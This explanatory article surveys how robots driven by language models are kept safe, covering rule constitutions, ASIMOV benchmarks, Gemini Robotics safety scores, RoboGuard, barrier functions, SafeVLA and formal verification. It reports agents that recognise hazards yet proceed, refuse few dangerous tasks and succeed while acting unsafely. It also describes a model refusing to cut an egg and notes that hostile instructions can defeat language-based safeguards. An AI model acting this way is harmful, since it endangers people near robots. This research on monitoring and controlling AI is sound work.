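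Sermanet and colleagues also favor having a constitution because small, fast models may have less common sense and because people can read and edit written rules. Rules become harder to read and edit as they get longer. At about six characters per word, the best constitution has roughly 50,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read.

Amending the rules didn't always help. Five rounds of amendments raised the average score of one set of 32 picture-based rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

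The researchers also had the model judge instructions during live video calls. It approved cutting a banana with a knife, but rejected the cut when a hand was on the board instead. In another trial, it rejected cutting the banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it treated as a living thing. The researchers consider this a moral judgement rather than an error, since some people would agree with it. No constitution can match everyone's judgement in such cases, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic target.

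### Refusing, asking for help and stopping

A later benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, added rules about a particular robot's body, such as how much force it may use and how far it can reach. These are harder to follow because the model has to combine the rule with what it sees. For instance, whether a pot is too heavy for the robot depends on how much water is in it. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such rules at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

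By then, Google DeepMind was using language models to supervise robots as well as to answer questions about them. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planning model that directs a VLA and reasons explicitly about possible safety violations. In one demonstration, a model processed a video of a child near an electrical socket, identified the risk of a shock, and estimated the last moment when someone could intervene.

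In July 2026, the company released Gemini Robotics 2 along with ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for this supervising role. According to Parada, it measures whether the embodied reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls (requests to run another program, such as a movement model), whether it can predict that a task is impossible, and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. Ideally, a robot that can't lift a full pot would recognise the problem before spilling the water, then ask what to do.

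Google's launch posts don't include scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, which are in a separate technical report, but they do chart the results of two other safety tests. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives the figures:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
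| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 1.6 was only four months old, so the improvement was fast. It also did worse than both general-purpose models, which suggests that training a model for robots doesn't automatically make it good at robot safety. Opus 5 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at following instructions but worse at detecting people, so a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. All of these are Google's own results.

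A 93% score would be low for a safety function. If someone comes within a metre of the robot 20 times a day, and the remaining 7% are all cases where the model overlooks the person, it would miss someone 1.4 times a day on average. Speed is also a problem. Utomo reports that the streaming version of ER 2 accepts one image per second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s can cover the metre between two images.

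ER 2 also needs to detect when it is failing so that it can ask for help. Google tested how well the model could classify a task's progress into five levels from start to finish. It was right 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models tested. Some of the errors may be harmless confusions between neighbouring levels, but a robot that wrongly classifies a task as nearly finished is less likely to ask for help.

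Google DeepMind doesn't present these models as certified safety systems. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that version 1.5's feature for stopping near people was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the newer version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model wherever a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, that would rule out using it in a humanoid that carries a hot pan through a family kitchen.

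The company has since released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which can change a robot's path to avoid hazards as it works. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports that this raised the share of tasks completed safely near people by 43%. Without the starting rate, the size of the improvement is hard to judge, because a 43% increase could be from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%.

### Approving a plan and acting safely

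A model that judges a plan usually receives the relevant facts with the question, but a robot has to find them itself. If a tester writes "a child is asleep under the blanket", almost any current model will judge it unsafe to pull the blanket away. A robot in the same room would see only the blanket and would have to infer that somebody might be under it.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical work, reports results that fit this distinction. Some agents reliably approved valid actions when given all the evidence, but succeeded far less often on the same cases when they had to gather the evidence and act on it. Another agent reasoned explicitly about obstacles, then produced plans that ignored them. In another study, researchers let a frontier model control a robot's gripper directly and had to stop the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

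Models can also recognise a hazard and carry on regardless. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes AGENTSAFE, a test with 1,350 hazardous tasks in which even models with strong perception refused almost none. In SafeAgentBench, a similar test from 2024, agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous household instructions. Those agents used much older models, such as GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models would refuse.

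Refusing dangerous instructions is easier than avoiding the many hazards that arise while carrying out harmless ones. A robot asked to fry an egg, for example, has to keep the towel away from the burner and turn off the stove afterwards. IS-Bench tests this with 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks and checks whether the agent deals with each risk at the right point in the task. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they finished fewer tasks.

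A robot can complete a task but behave unsafely while doing it. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested VLAs in 66 basic scenarios and found that such unsafe successes were common. For example, a robot might put a cup on the right shelf but swing it past somebody's face on the way. A test that checks only the cup's final position will count this as a success.

Robots behave less safely when their camera images are poor, even if the written rules stay the same. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, the evaluator Robocurve found that robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold in 27% of its tests, and in 88% when it blurred the camera images. Several of the instructions in these tests were meant to be dangerous, so neither figure is an accident rate.

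### Turning rules into formulas

Researchers have tried at least three ways to make a robot's movements follow its model's judgement more reliably. The first is to translate the written rules into logic and check the robot's plan against them. RoboGuard does this (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*).

RoboGuard has two stages. In the first, a language model separate from the robot's planner reads the general rules and a description of the surroundings, and works out what the rules require there. Suppose the rule is to keep knives away from children, and the robot's map shows a child in the living room. The model could then write

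□(holding a knife → ¬in the living room),

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". In the second stage, a conventional program compares the plan with the formula. If the plan is to carry a knife to the living room to open a parcel, the program looks for the closest plan that satisfies the formula, such as bringing the parcel to the kitchen.

In tests with deliberately harmful instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without making it worse at safe ones. An engineer can prove that the program in its second stage enforces the formula, which is a clear advantage over asking a language model to judge the plan. But the proof doesn't show that the formula is right. If the child has moved from the living room to the kitchen since the robot last updated its map, the robot will still keep the knife out of the living room and will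 use it in the kitchen, next to the child.

These guardrails can also only catch a hazard that appears in the plan. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that guardrails based on this kind of logic are good at blocking explicit hazards but have trouble with risks that develop while the robot follows a neutral instruction. It also objects that they usually stop the task, which could, for example, leave an egg in the pan. RoboGuard partly addresses this second objection by searching for an alternative plan.

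### Keeping the cup away from the laptop

A formula about rooms doesn't control the path of the robot's hand. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the control barrier functions that keep narrow robots at a safe distance, and adds a way to choose the barriers based on the meaning of the scene.

Their system builds a three-dimensional map of the room and labels the objects in it. A language model then lists what would be unsafe with the object in the robot's hand. For a cup of water, the list might include passing the cup above the laptop, tilting it, and moving carelessly near electronics. The system converts each item into a limit on position, angle or speed, and the safety filter enforces these limits. The researchers demonstrated it with a person steering the arm and with learned controllers in a real kitchen.

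A simple barrier for the laptop would be h = r − 0.3, where r is the horizontal distance in metres from the cup to the middle of the laptop. The filter then keeps the cup at least 30 cm from the middle. The corners of a laptop that measures 34 by 24 cm are about 21 cm from its middle, which leaves a margin of 9 cm. If the map places the laptop 10 cm from its true position, the cup can pass over a corner even though the filter is working as designed. If the system mistakes the laptop for a tray, it sets no barrier around it.

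This design connects words to movement most directly, and it is fast because the language model doesn't have to run at every step. But it can express only rules about where things are and how they move, so it can't express a rule that depends on what is in a glass.

### Penalties during training

The third method changes the VLA itself. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA in simulated homes with a reward for finishing the task and a separate cost for unsafe events, such as knocking over fragile objects. The aim is to

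maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ b,

where J_R is the average task reward, J_C the average safety cost and b the highest cost that the developers allow. In practice, the training maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − b),

and raises the penalty λ for as long as the cost exceeds b. Suppose b = 1 and λ = 2. A careless policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5 scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2. A careful one with a reward of 8 and a cost of 1 scores 8, so the training favours it.

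SafeVLA reduced the total penalty for safety violations by about 84% compared with the best earlier method, and its success rate was nearly 4 percentage points higher. This suggests that a robot can learn to avoid many accidents without becoming less useful. In IS-Bench, by contrast, safety-conscious prompts made agents finish fewer tasks.

But the limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it and still break something valuable from time to time. During training, the simulator tracks exactly what the robot has hit. A real robot has only its camera images, and the trained network doesn't calculate any cost while it runs. If the network fails to detect a wine glass against a white wall, nothing else in this design will stop the arm.

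### Several imperfect layers

Since all three methods depend on perception, developers combine them with safeguards that don't require the robot to identify what is around it. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends an embodied reasoning model for semantic safety, with two layers of safeguards below it. In the first layer, low-level controllers plan collision-free paths, keep the robot balanced and control its force. The second layer is a set of functional safety mechanisms for the particular robot, such as an emergency stop.

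When a robot puts away knives, the reasoning model could refuse to hand one to a child, the controllers could keep the arm from hitting the cupboard, and a safety circuit could stop the motors if a joint moves too fast. Each layer can work even if the one above it has made a mistake. For the top layer, Sermanet and colleagues propose putting the constitution in a physically separate "safety brain" that checks every instruction on its way to the robot's body. They haven't built it, and they warn that it would fail if its camera images couldn't be trusted.

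Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each miss 10% of hazards independently, only 0.1% get past all three. This calculation applies only to hazards that every layer could detect. The reasoning model, the controllers and the safety circuit might all react to a fast-moving arm. But when the robot is about to pour bleach into a drinking glass, the path is clear, the force is low and no joint is moving too fast. Only the reasoning model could detect the hazard, so the chance of missing it is still 10%. The layers give the least protection against hazards like this one, which are the reason semantic rules are needed.

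Hostile instructions can also defeat safeguards that rely on language.

The layers can be tested separately, but someone still has to approve the whole robot for a particular place. *ARC* argues that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but not sufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without certifying the system or settling what a specific robot may do at a specific site. This argument favours *ARC*'s own scheme for filling the gap, but it is sound. The same model could be acceptable in a padded robot that folds towels and unacceptable in one that cooks.

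### Proofs about a kitchen

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go beyond layers and tests and propose building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound a probability instead of giving complete certainty.

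The distance rule for a welding cell is a small version of this. In its world model, a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the arm brakes within a known time. The specification is that the person and the arm don't touch while the arm is moving, and the proof is a short calculation. The proposal would extend this reasoning to much more complicated systems.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model and not to the world itself. He also doubts that anyone could collect enough accurate data about the starting conditions to model the most important risks. A short inequality shows how this limits the guarantee:

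P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

Here ε is the chance of harm that the proof allows when the world behaves as the model assumes, and δ is the chance that it doesn't. If ε is one in a million but one situation in 1,000 falls outside the model, the bound is about one in 1,000. Better proofs would barely lower that bound, because they reduce only ε. Reducing δ requires better knowledge of kitchens, children and bleach bottles.

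Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty or deliberately assume the worst, as engineers already do when they assume that everyone near a robot is walking towards it. This works well for distance, where the worst case only makes the robot slow down, but is less practical for identifying what something is. A robot that assumes there may be a child under every blanket will never make a bed, and one that assumes every clear liquid is poisonous can't pour a glass of water. To be useful, the robot has to rule out the worst case by looking, which brings back the perception errors that the proof was supposed to avoid.

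Learned world models are improving and may help with testing. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) uses a video generator to evaluate robot policies. Earlier work had mostly done this for situations close to the training data, but the team reports that video models can also cover unfamiliar ones. A developer could use such a simulator to try thousands of scenes with a toddler and a hot pan without endangering anybody. But the generator is a neural network trained on examples, and its video of spilling oil may look realistic and still be wrong about where the oil goes. Testing in the simulator can reveal failures nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't provide a bound on δ.

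The critics seem right about household robots for now, at least for rules about meaning. Proofs are more promising for limits on speed, force and distance, where the model needs to describe only the robot's body and how fast people can move.
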